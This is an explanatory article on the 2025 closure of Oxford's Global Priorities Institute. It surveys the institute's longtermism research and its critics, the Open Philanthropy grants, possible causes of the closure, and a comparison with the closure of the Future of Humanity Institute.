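# The 2025 closure of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute

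## What the institute was and what it studied

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, closed at the end of July 2025, seven years after it opened. The closing notice on its website gives the date and a history of its work, but no reason for the closure.

GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning, and to act on what they find. Someone with a fixed sum to give away might wonder whether it would do more against malaria, factory farming or future pandemics. These causes are hard to compare because they help different beings, at different times, with very different odds of success. Global priorities research is the study of such comparisons. Its aim is to find which problems most deserve scarce resources, judged by impartial good, meaning that a stranger's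 welfare counts as much as a neighbour's. GPI's early work centred on one answer, longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define in *Essays on Longtermism* as, roughly, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They have thousands or even millions of years in mind.

The institute formally began in January 2018. That April the University of Oxford thanked three donors in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018): the financier Luke Ding, the investor Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. GPI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which already housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the university said GPI would also work closely with the economics department. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. Its other first researchers were the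 philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism.

By January 2022 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had 15 full-time researchers, many of them postdoctoral fellows on fixed-term contracts. The first two fellowships ran for four years, and GPI asked holders to spend at least half their time on its own research agenda, according to the advertisement in its *New releases*. Economists joined more slowly than philosophers, and the first two full-time postdoctoral economists arrived only in autumn 2020. GPI also ran a predoctoral research programme in economics, which began in January 2019, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page.

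Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, followed Greaves as director. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, posted in April 2023, that she wanted GPI to do more empirical economics, expand into psychology, and explore whether it could say anything useful about AI. Her own research had made her wary of confident rankings. She had once tried to pool the evidence on bednets, deworming drugs and cash transfers to find the best intervention for a given outcome, but the results varied too much from place to place.

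In November 2018, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) said that it aimed to found global priorities research as an academic field. Much of its effort went into working with academics outside the institute. It held 20 academic workshops over its life. Three online workshops between December 2020 and June 2021 drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from elsewhere. Two lecture series, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, brought in outside speakers, and a summer programme paired early-career academics with GPI researchers.

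### Why inside a university

Michelle Hutchinson, who handled operations while GPI was getting started, explained why it was set up at a university in the podcast interview *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas of intellectuals* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). She hoped GPI would begin an "academic wing" for effective altruism. Several of the movement's founders were academics but had mostly done their effective altruist work in their spare time.

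Part of her case was that some very good researchers would join only if the job kept an academic career open, since a top professorship is hard to get for anyone who has left academia. The half-and-half contract also helped keep that career open. Papers on GPI's topics might be hard to publish in leading journals, so fellows could spend the other half of their time on work those journals were more likely to publish.

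She also worried that effective altruists, with their quick answers and growing resources, could lose standing as advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had. Both fields won press attention early, but by her account their advocates were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to shut them out. She found a more hopeful precedent in neoliberal economics, though she was not endorsing its ideas. It moved from the fringe in the 1940s to dominance a few decades later, partly because its backers built a base in universities. These were a founder's hopes, and one movement's success is weak evidence of what a university base would do for another.

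As part of Oxford, the institute had to follow rules that a charity would not have faced. It had to belong to a faculty, and being in the philosophy faculty put off economists, who wanted to be in the economics department. The university also required the institute to have the money for a whole contract before hiring anyone, and a permanent post needed an endowment of around £5 million. The name also had to suit the university. People had first called the project the Institute for Effective Altruism, but Hutchinson wanted a broader name that would still fit in a hundred years.

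GPI wrote for both academics and effective altruists. In its January 2022 report, it admitted that it risked becoming too "ivory-tower", focused on the concerns of academic philosophy and economics at the expense of people deciding where to give. Its fellows met in working groups to brainstorm a topic and rank possible papers, partly by how much each would engage other academics and partly by its value to effective altruists.

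### Strong longtermism and the case against it

The best-known product of this system is *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, two of the founding researchers. They defend a more demanding view than longtermism, which is that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. More precisely, any option that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best for the far future, and it must do much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future can start as late as a century from now. The thesis covers how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is allowed, and which career to choose. Greaves and MacAskill judge the value of an option by the information available at the time of choosing. A parallel version of the thesis concerns what people ought to do.

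"The Case for Strong Longtermism" tests its claim against a near-term alternative, insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria. These save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper then estimates the number of future people. Its main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and digital minds. Its low estimate is 10^18. Its "restricted" estimate, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century.

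Asteroid detection is a case with fairly solid inputs. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had tracked every asteroid of 10 kilometres or more across 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact of that size would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this risk by a twentieth, through deflection, bunkers and stored food. They estimate that each $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of human extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16. If there are 10^24 future people, that $100 saves 500 million lives in expectation. It saves 500 on the low estimate and 0.05 on the restricted one, which is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save.

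That money is already spent, though, and the next asteroid dollar buys less. The paper repeats the exercise for three things a society could still fund:

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^24 are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
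| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the right-hand column, only AI does better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figure. It comes from their judgement that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion well spent would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. So for a reader who doubts the huge population estimates, the case depends on the least well-supported number in the paper.

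It is also uncertain whether anyone can influence events so far in the future. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, builds that doubt into a model that compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. Spending it on preventing an existential catastrophe has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making the difference. To get that probability, Tarsney estimates that humanity will work about 10^16 hours in the next thousand years and that $1 million pays for 20,000 of them, or two trillionths of the total. The probability in the model is a hundredth of that share.

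Even if the money saves humanity from extinction, a later catastrophe could still wipe humanity out, and the benefit would then be limited to the years in between. Tarsney calls events that cancel the difference in this way "exogenous nullifying events", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. The model assigns them a constant yearly rate and weights the value of each future year by the chance that no such event has happened yet. If people settle space at a steady speed, the resources they reach grow with the cube of time, while that chance shrinks exponentially.

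With mostly cautious inputs, the longtermist option wins if the yearly rate of nullifying events is below about 0.000135, or roughly 1.3% per century. The most pessimistic estimate Tarsney found in the academic literature, from the astronomer Martin Rees, gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving this century. As a constant rate, that is about fifty times too high for the longtermist option to win. But nobody knows the rate, and even a small credence that it is very low greatly raises the option's expected value. Tarsney's conclusion is therefore mixed. The case for longtermism looks robust for anyone who maximises expected value and is willing to let tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs decide the matter, a willingness philosophers call "fanaticism". On some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

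Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes the usual calculations for treating the prevention of one extinction as if it secured the whole future. They leave out the risk that humanity will face in every later century. If that risk stays at 20% per century, which is near some longtermists' estimates for this century, humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving the first century, a 0.8 × 0.8 chance of surviving the first two, and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four expected centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future people, compared with 100 trillion in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate.

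The same calculation for the asteroid survey also depends heavily on this. Averting extinction this century now counts as saving about 50 billion lives, those of this century and the four expected after it. Multiplying by 5 × 10^-16 gives 0.000025 lives saved per $100, a thousandth of what bednets achieve. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the survey still saves only a fiftieth as many lives per dollar as bednets. It saves more than bednets if the risk is below one in 5,000 per century.

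Thorstad uses biosecurity as an example. In an earlier model, a $250 billion programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, using one of three sets of risk figures. With a background risk of 20% per century, the cost becomes $7,100 to $20,000. It rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, compared with around $100 for good global health work. Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if the risk stays high afterwards, although people usually cite a high risk of extinction as a reason to work on preventing it.

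Longtermists can reply that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils hypothesis. The paper mostly sets this hypothesis aside. Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates require only a modest credence in some such long, safe future, so much of the disagreement is about how much credence it deserves.

Tarsney and Thorstad both did this work as GPI researchers. In October 2025, Thorstad told Haimes, host of the *Into AI Safety* podcast, that longtermism had at first been mostly a job, part of a 2020 postdoc under Greaves. By then Thorstad had become one of the view's most persistent critics and was writing a book against it, but still called Greaves one of the best philosophers alive. Greaves and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Jacob Barrett, another GPI philosopher, and included both supporters and critics. The criticism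 from within GPI still shared many assumptions with longtermism. In the paper on the arithmetic, Thorstad grants that outcomes are better the more total welfare they contain, an assumption that many philosophers outside GPI would have challenged first.

### The agendas of November 2024

In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute replaced the research agenda shared by philosophy and economics with separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. The philosophy agenda covered the ethics of the long-term future, the minds and welfare of nonhuman beings, the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and general questions about setting priorities. Half of the economics agenda covered methods, such as forecasting and measuring cost-effectiveness, and the other half covered applied topics, including growth, population, inequality, catastrophic risk and AI. Psychology, the newest of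 the three fields, was to study the beliefs and judgements behind decisions on matters like AI, pandemics and nuclear conflict. One commenter on the announcement thought this gave individual minds too much weight, arguing that institutions and politics shape most such decisions and that psychology might deserve 5 to 20% of a serious programme on them.

AI became a much larger part of GPI's research after 2018. That year its working groups covered seven topics, including fanaticism, coordination between donors and long-run economic growth, but none was specifically about AI. The closing page lists 13 philosophy papers under risks from AI, all but one dated 2024 or 2025. Journals are slow to publish, so the work began earlier than those dates. Several of the papers, by Elliott Thornley, are about how to design AI agents that will let people shut them down. In his papers, Thorstad argues against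 two common reasons for expecting catastrophe.

Nine more philosophy papers are about digital minds, meaning AI systems or other digital beings that might be conscious. Digital beings were part of the case for strong longtermism from the start. The largest future in Greaves and MacAskill's paper, with 10^45 lives, is a galaxy settled by them. By 2025 GPI's researchers were working on nearer-term questions. Its psychologists studied whether people are reluctant to harm an AI system and how society might respond to one that seemed sentient, and Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed experts on when digital minds might arrive.

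## How the institute closed and what reasons are on record

The Global Priorities Institute (2024) announced those agendas on 29 November in an EA Forum post, *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas*. One reader asked how GPI could broaden its scope when its budget seemed to be falling. Vivalt, GPI's director, replied on 1 December that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, would be acting director. She did not mention any plan to close GPI.

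Vivalt wrote that GPI had only "stubs" for economics and psychology, and that most of the work it supported in those fields took place at other universities. GPI contributed ideas, discussion and events to that work, not money. She took this as a sign that global priorities research had matured, but did not argue that the field no longer needed a central institute. She expected GPI to have most of its impact through this outside network, which assumes that GPI would continue to exist.

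The agendas are weak evidence that nobody had planned the closure for long. GPI's staff had worked on them for almost two years, which would be strange if they expected to shut down within months. But Vivalt said the agendas were meant mainly for researchers elsewhere, which would make the work less strange even if staff expected the closure.

GPI's work continued into 2025. In March, its website still described the institute in the present tense. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025), the fifth working paper in that year's series, continued the earlier work on shutdownable agents. Public pages were updated slowly after the change of director. In April, Reuben College's staff profile *Adam Bales* still listed Bales as assistant director, and the EA Forum page on GPI, last edited on 22 May, still named Vivalt as director. The University of Oxford still listed Mogensen as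 an assistant director in July, and the institute closed at the end of that month.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) included only one sentence about the closure itself in its closing notice. It gave the date and added that a community of interested researchers would carry on many threads of the work. The rest is a warm account of GPI's papers, workshops and training programmes, including the universities where 14 of its economics predocs went next. GPI also wrote that its agendas left "substantial room for further research", so it did not claim that its work was complete. The notice contains nothing about money, staff or the faculty. It also doesn't identify who made the decision, which could have been GPI's own leaders, the Faculty of Philosophy or the university. GPI's website is now an archive of papers and agendas, with a sign-up form for news of any future research that continues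 its mission.

Web and news searches found no explanation from the university, the faculty, Greaves, Mogensen or Open Philanthropy, though one may exist on their own websites. Vivalt's comment explains only her own departure, eight months before the closure. The causes discussed below are therefore possibilities that each fit some of the evidence. As far as those searches show, nobody in a position to know has publicly confirmed any of them.

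### The grants

GPI began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum. The donors were presumably Ding and Chandaria, whom the University of Oxford thanked at the opening. Open Philanthropy's £2 million appears to be part of its first award listed below, which it increased in August 2019, so adding the two figures would count the £2 million twice.

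| Open Philanthropy's awards to GPI | Sum | Intended period | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with the 2019 supplement | £2,410,953 ($3,112,969) | Five years | Americans for Oxford |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not known | University of Oxford |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 ($3,333,997) | Four years | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 ($2,296,001) | Two years | Not known |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2,506,291) | Not known | Effective Ventures |
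| October 2023 (two grants) | £2,395,000 ($3,078,461) | Not known | Effective Ventures and University of Oxford |

These awards total about $17.6 million. The last three, made within 14 months, account for about $7.9 million. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of GPI grants had no entry after October 2023, 21 months before GPI closed.

The simplest financial explanation is that the grants ran out. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, recorded the June 2021 grant as lasting four years and the August 2022 grant as lasting two. If each term began in the month of the award, the 2022 grant would have ended around August 2024 and the 2021 grant around June 2025, a month before the institute closed.

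That match is the best single piece of evidence for a financial cause, but it is weaker than it looks, because a grant period can start months after the award and a grantee can spend money more slowly than planned. The 2023 awards matter more because they were the last and together came to £4.46 million. Open Philanthropy described both the February award and the October pair as support for operational costs and gave no end dates. Depending on GPI's spending, that money could have run out well before July 2025 or lasted well beyond it.

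The reader who questioned Vivalt in 2024 had used the same list, which showed an Open Philanthropy award roughly every six months until October 2023 and then none for a year. GPI had also not run the Global Priorities Fellowship, its programme for PhD students, in 2024, and the reader had the impression that it had stopped hiring postdocs. Vivalt agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously" but called the overall picture misleading. She wrote that GPI had other funders, that grants could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates on the list did not match when GPI applied for or received the money.

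Saving money was not GPI's main reason for skipping the fellowship either. Running it took up a great deal of researchers' time at one point in the year, and most of the benefit came from the top few participants, so GPI could run it less often, select more strictly and lose little. Vivalt did not address the point about postdocs, but she had said that she would not correct every inaccuracy, so her silence does not show whether it was right. The reader added a correction and apologised.

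Eight months before GPI closed, its director said that money had become tighter, but nobody has shown that it ran out. GPI's final accounts would help more than any other document to show whether it did. A large unspent balance in July 2025 would rule out a simple shortage. If the balance was close to zero, the next question would be whether GPI had asked Open Philanthropy for more and what answer it got.

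### The funder's priorities

Open Philanthropy might have stopped funding GPI because it came to care more about AI than about the foundations of ethics. Its stated reasons for supporting GPI changed over time. In 2018 it put the grant under its interest in supporting effective altruism. By 2021 the stated purpose was to help more people do research on humanity's long-run future. From August 2022 it filed the awards under global catastrophic risks, an area that includes AI and pandemics. A grantmaker focused on reducing such risks may place little value on even a very good paper on population ethics.

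But Open Philanthropy made three awards to GPI under the new heading, and the last was the largest. GPI's research was also moving towards AI, so if Open Philanthropy wanted more work on AI, GPI was becoming a better fit.

Some donors were also still willing to fund this kind of philosophy after the closure. The London School of Economics (LSE) advertised two posts in a new group led by Mogensen, each with four years of funding. LSE counted an ability to work on AI in applicants' favour but did not require it, according to its *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*. These posts make it less likely that funding for the whole field had run out. Open Philanthropy may still have decided to stop funding GPI, but only its internal records on GPI, or someone who took part in any such decision, could show whether it did and why.

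### The director and the fellows

Vivalt still had to teach at Toronto in her first autumn as director. She expected "a very busy few years" at GPI, but an academic on leave has a permanent job to return to, so an institute that hires one will probably need another director before long. She resigned after about two years. An institute without a permanent head has difficulty raising money and recruiting senior staff, so her departure could have turned a manageable funding problem into one that forced GPI to close.

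Vivalt's departure does not look like a sufficient cause of the closure. GPI had already continued through one change of director, when Vivalt followed Greaves. Calling Bales an acting director "in the interim" also suggests that in December 2024 people at GPI still expected to appoint someone permanent. An advertisement for the job would help date the decision to close. If the faculty placed one in early 2025, the decision probably came later, but if it chose not to, the decision may have come before Vivalt left or soon after.

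GPI's reliance on fixed-term research contracts also made it fragile. Open Philanthropy's first grant was meant to pay for three early-career fellows without tenure, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Good Ventures recorded the April 2020 award as funding for more such fellows. No grant in the table was large enough to endow a permanent post, and Oxford wanted the money for each fixed-term contract up front. GPI therefore had to keep raising money and hiring just to stay the same size. If it stopped for two or three years, it would shrink as contracts ended, even if no one was dismissed.

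This may well be how GPI wound down, if the reader was right about postdoc hiring. But GPI had relied on fixed-term staff since it opened, and it had still grown for years. The contracts could explain why a pause in hiring would close the institute, but not the pause itself. A list of end dates would show whether most contracts were due to end around July 2025 or whether GPI, the faculty or the university ended some early.

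### Effective Ventures and the fall of FTX

Much of GPI's last known funding passed through Effective Ventures, a group of charities that acted as the legal home for several effective altruist projects. According to Good Ventures, this included all of the February 2023 award and part of the two October awards. Effective Ventures then began to break up. Good Ventures recorded that in May 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures $460,000 towards the cost of turning one of its projects, the Centre for Effective Altruism, into a separate organisation.

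Effective Ventures' restructuring could have made it harder to get money to GPI, especially for costs that were easier to pay from outside the university, but it is unlikely to have caused the closure. GPI belonged to Oxford, so it did not need a new legal home when Effective Ventures let its projects go. Open Philanthropy had also funded it directly through the university and through Americans for Oxford, the university's American fundraising charity. The restructuring would matter more if Effective Ventures' accounts showed that a large sum for GPI got stuck there.

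The last possibility is that effective altruism had become an embarrassment to the university. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors, and MacAskill, one of GPI's first researchers, had advised FTX's grantmaking fund. After that, a university might reasonably have had doubts about an institute so closely tied to the movement.

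The timing does not fit this explanation very well. GPI stayed open for 32 months after the collapse. Vivalt took over as director soon after it, and Open Philanthropy made both of its 2023 awards later, with part of the second going through Oxford. The university was also due to host a two-day workshop on global priorities research in June 2026, according to PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. That would be odd if Oxford wanted nothing more to do with the subject, although a workshop is a much smaller commitment than an institute.

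FTX's collapse may have hurt GPI more through lost funding than through reputation. None of the grants in the table came from FTX, but the collapse removed a large source of money for effective altruist projects, many of which then had to turn to the remaining donors. That would fit Vivalt's remark about a tighter funding environment, though she did not mention FTX. Evidence for the reputational explanation would be faculty minutes or a donor's letter in which someone gives reputation as a reason to stop supporting GPI.

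## The Future of Humanity Institute's closure and Oxford's part in both cases

GPI was the second institute that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy lost in 15 months. The first was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Its researchers worked on what they called big-picture questions, above all existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* made FHI famous for its work on the dangers of AI. Far more is on record about FHI's closure than about GPI's, though nearly all of it comes from people who worked at FHI.

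### How FHI closed

Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In his account, FHI did not lack money in its later years. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 staff, but much of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. Sandberg attributed this to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and to the hiring freezes that followed.

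In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late that year and attributes it to the university, while FHI's own people blame the faculty. FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed that the freezes and similar measures were meant to throttle their work.

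A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because the institute had to recruit constantly. Sandberg explains that it hired people on two- or three-year contracts, since dismissing anyone at Oxford was close to impossible, and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts when the freeze began, only about 12 would have remained three years later.

People also left for other reasons. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned that August. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 headcount. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration, left that month, and the faculty provided a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

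The senior researchers discussed possible solutions, which were hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could stick to research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics, but none of these happened. Staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough reports only the suspicion. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to argue to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. By the staff's account, this was badly received.

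In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, found out about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted a computer back. FHI closed on 16 April. In a statement that senior researcher Toby Ord posted on its website, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

Sandberg called it a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and said that getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. In another case, a donor offered to pay for a larger version of FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project. This would have required hiring outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened because accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university.

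### The case against FHI

Oxford has said very little. A spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, the student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The only specific reason on record comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted this. The philosophy news site Daily Nous pointed out in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that the faculty had never made its reasons for the freeze public.

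The bandwidth explanation is more plausible than it may sound, because FHI had grown larger than the faculty that administered it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty, which mainly teaches philosophy, had to handle hiring and grants for biosecurity experts, computer scientists and their assistants. It also benefited less from FHI than the institute's fame would suggest. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

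Some of the harshest criticism of FHI came from people who had worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI administrator, commented on the EA Forum when Pablo (2024) shared *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* there. He guessed that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing FHI's relationship with the faculty did more than anything else to cause the closure. He had left long before the freeze, so he knew the early years better than the last ones. But he also wrote that the problems could have been fixed early on, before both sides became so frustrated.

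Cotton-Barratt had made a gentler version of the same criticism in a 2021 resignation letter, calling Bostrom a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg admitted that FHI had put too little effort into university politics and had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Staff also caused petty irritation by using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel.

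Carrick Flynn, who had dealt with the 308 emails, took the opposite view in Pablo's thread: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right, since Bostrom may have neglected the faculty for years and the faculty may still have overreacted. The faculty has not said what it asked FHI to change before FHI could hire freely again, and one would need to know that to judge whether the faculty overreacted.

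The controversy over a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996 probably did not cause the closure. In January 2023 he learned that a critic was about to release the email, and published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked whether the email had played any part in the decision to close FHI, the university said it had not.

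A commenter on another forum post, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, gives some independent support for this. The commenter had taken part in a review of FHI's position within Oxford before the email came out, and thought the email could not have helped FHI win allies, but that relations with the faculty and university were "already highly dysfunctional". The freeze was by then more than two years old. But the suspension made a rescue harder. Bostrom could not contact colleagues, and the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

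Another commenter on the same post sympathised with Oxford, saying that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, and cited a paper proposing a national institute for biological security. Someone replied that social scientists at universities recommend policies all the time, often far more controversial ones. The reply seems right, and nothing Oxford has said suggests it objected to what FHI published.

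### The two closures side by side

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | Faculty of Philosophy |
| Main known funder in later years | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| Hiring in the last two years | Frozen, with occasional exceptions | Unclear; one outside reader thought postdoc hiring had stopped |
| Publishing in the last two years | Yes, including work on AI consciousness | Yes, including new research agendas |
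| Who announced the end | FHI, on its website | GPI, on its website |
| Reason given | "Administrative headwinds" (FHI); lack of "operational bandwidth" (Oxford, according to Bostrom) | None |
| What the leaders did next | Bostrom left Oxford for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Vivalt had resigned eight months earlier; Mogensen went on to lead a group at LSE |

The two cases differ most in hiring. FHI had money for staff but could not get permission to use it. GPI's director said in 2024 that money was tighter, and no one has reported that the faculty stopped GPI from hiring. A former FHI employee wrote on the EA Forum that GPI kept recruiting long after FHI no longer could, although both were in the same faculty and used the same offices. A pause in hiring across Oxford during the pandemic, which another forum user had suggested as the cause, would not explain why GPI could start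 hiring again and FHI could not.

In an online discussion of FHI's closure in 2024, one commenter thought it might be worth studying how GPI had apparently dealt with Oxford better. In the book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) noted that GPI had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy and called it "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". GPI's fellows had time set aside for journal papers, the sort of output Bowerman said the faculty valued. But the commenter and Ough were outsiders, and GPI's relations with the faculty could have worsened later without their knowing.

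The directors also left in different ways. Bostrom ran FHI for its whole existence and later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. A commenter in Pablo's thread found that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative had registered as a company in August 2023, a few months before the faculty's decision on contracts, so Bostrom or his colleagues may have been preparing to work outside Oxford before FHI's fate was certain. Vivalt gave personal reasons for leaving GPI and did not cite a quarrel with Oxford.

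### Did Oxford push out effective altruism?

Supporters of this view can point out that the faculty lost two institutes closely linked to effective altruism in little more than a year. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, apparently out of personal grudges, and had rarely taken much pride in it. FHI had moved into Trajan House, an office building it shared with GPI, the Centre and similar charities, so the connection was obvious. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, guessed that the collapse of FTX and Bankman-Fried's conviction might have contributed to FHI's closure.

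The FTX scandal cannot explain why FHI's trouble started, because its freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed, when effective altruism had a much better reputation. The scandal may have made the faculty less willing to relent.

GPI's history is stronger evidence against a campaign. FHI is older than effective altruism, and Bostrom came to FHI's subjects through transhumanism, a movement to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. GPI came directly out of effective altruism, so a faculty that wanted to get rid of the movement would have had little reason to take GPI in. Yet the faculty did so in 2018, when, according to several FHI staff, its relations with FHI got worse under a new chair. GPI then grew while FHI shrank. The faculty could have turned against the movement later, but there is no public evidence that it did.

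Oxford's actions after FHI closed fit either explanation. Within four months it announced the Human-Centered AI Lab, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes the lab replaced FHI and notes that its staff were entirely new. So the faculty seems to have had no objection to the subject. Someone who believes there was a campaign could argue that the faculty wanted the subject without the effective altruists, but a faculty that was merely tired of FHI's management would also have started again with new people.

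The shared host makes some connection between the closures plausible. The same officials may have dealt with both institutes, and after seeing what happened to FHI, GPI's staff and donors may have been less willing to commit themselves to Oxford for another five years. But the institutes also shared a main funder, Open Philanthropy, so the coincidence is no more reason to suspect the faculty than to suspect the funder. The 15-month gap between the closures is consistent with a single faculty policy carried out in two stages, but also with two institutes losing staff and money separately. The faculty is known to have made a series of decisions about FHI, but no such decision about GPI is on record.

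### With or without a decision

FHI's experience shows how a department can close an institute that outside donors pay for. FHI's grants went into an account within the faculty, and the university employed its staff, so FHI could not accept money or hire anyone without approval. The faculty could refuse new posts and grants, wait for people to leave, and then decline to renew the remaining contracts, without taking away any money or dismissing anyone mid-contract. Open Philanthropy could complain to the vice-chancellor, but it could not employ people at Oxford itself, so FHI could run out of staff with millions of pounds unspent.

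An institute can also close without its department deciding to close it. If a large grant ran out and nobody replaced it, an institute like GPI could not hire new fellows, and the existing ones would start applying for other jobs well before their contracts ended. The few people remaining might then agree on a closing date, and the faculty would only have to accept it.

In both cases, outsiders saw the staff list shrink and then a closure notice appear on the website. The faculty's role at FHI is known mainly because former staff described posts they could not fill and money they could not accept. GPI's former staff do not seem to have made similar complaints in public. This is only weak evidence in the faculty's favour, because academics who may want to work with Oxford again have good reason to be discreet.

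## Where the people, events and research went

Some of GPI's researchers kept their jobs after it closed. In November 2025, four months after the closure, the University of Oxford still listed Andreas Mogensen, Bradford Saad and Teruji Thomas as senior research fellows in philosophy. University pages can be slow to change, but Thomas's personal website, *teruji dot thomas*, gave the same job title that October. All three therefore seem to have stayed at GPI until it closed.

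### The researchers

Mogensen, who arrived at Oxford as a graduate student in 2008, has since left. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported in October that Mogensen had moved to LSE to lead the new Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG) with Thomas, who is now affiliated with both universities. Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, is still a professor at Oxford and works mainly on global prioritisation, according to an undated Rutgers profile, *Hilary Greaves*. Christian Tarsney, who used a model to test whether anyone can influence the far future, is at the University of Toronto.

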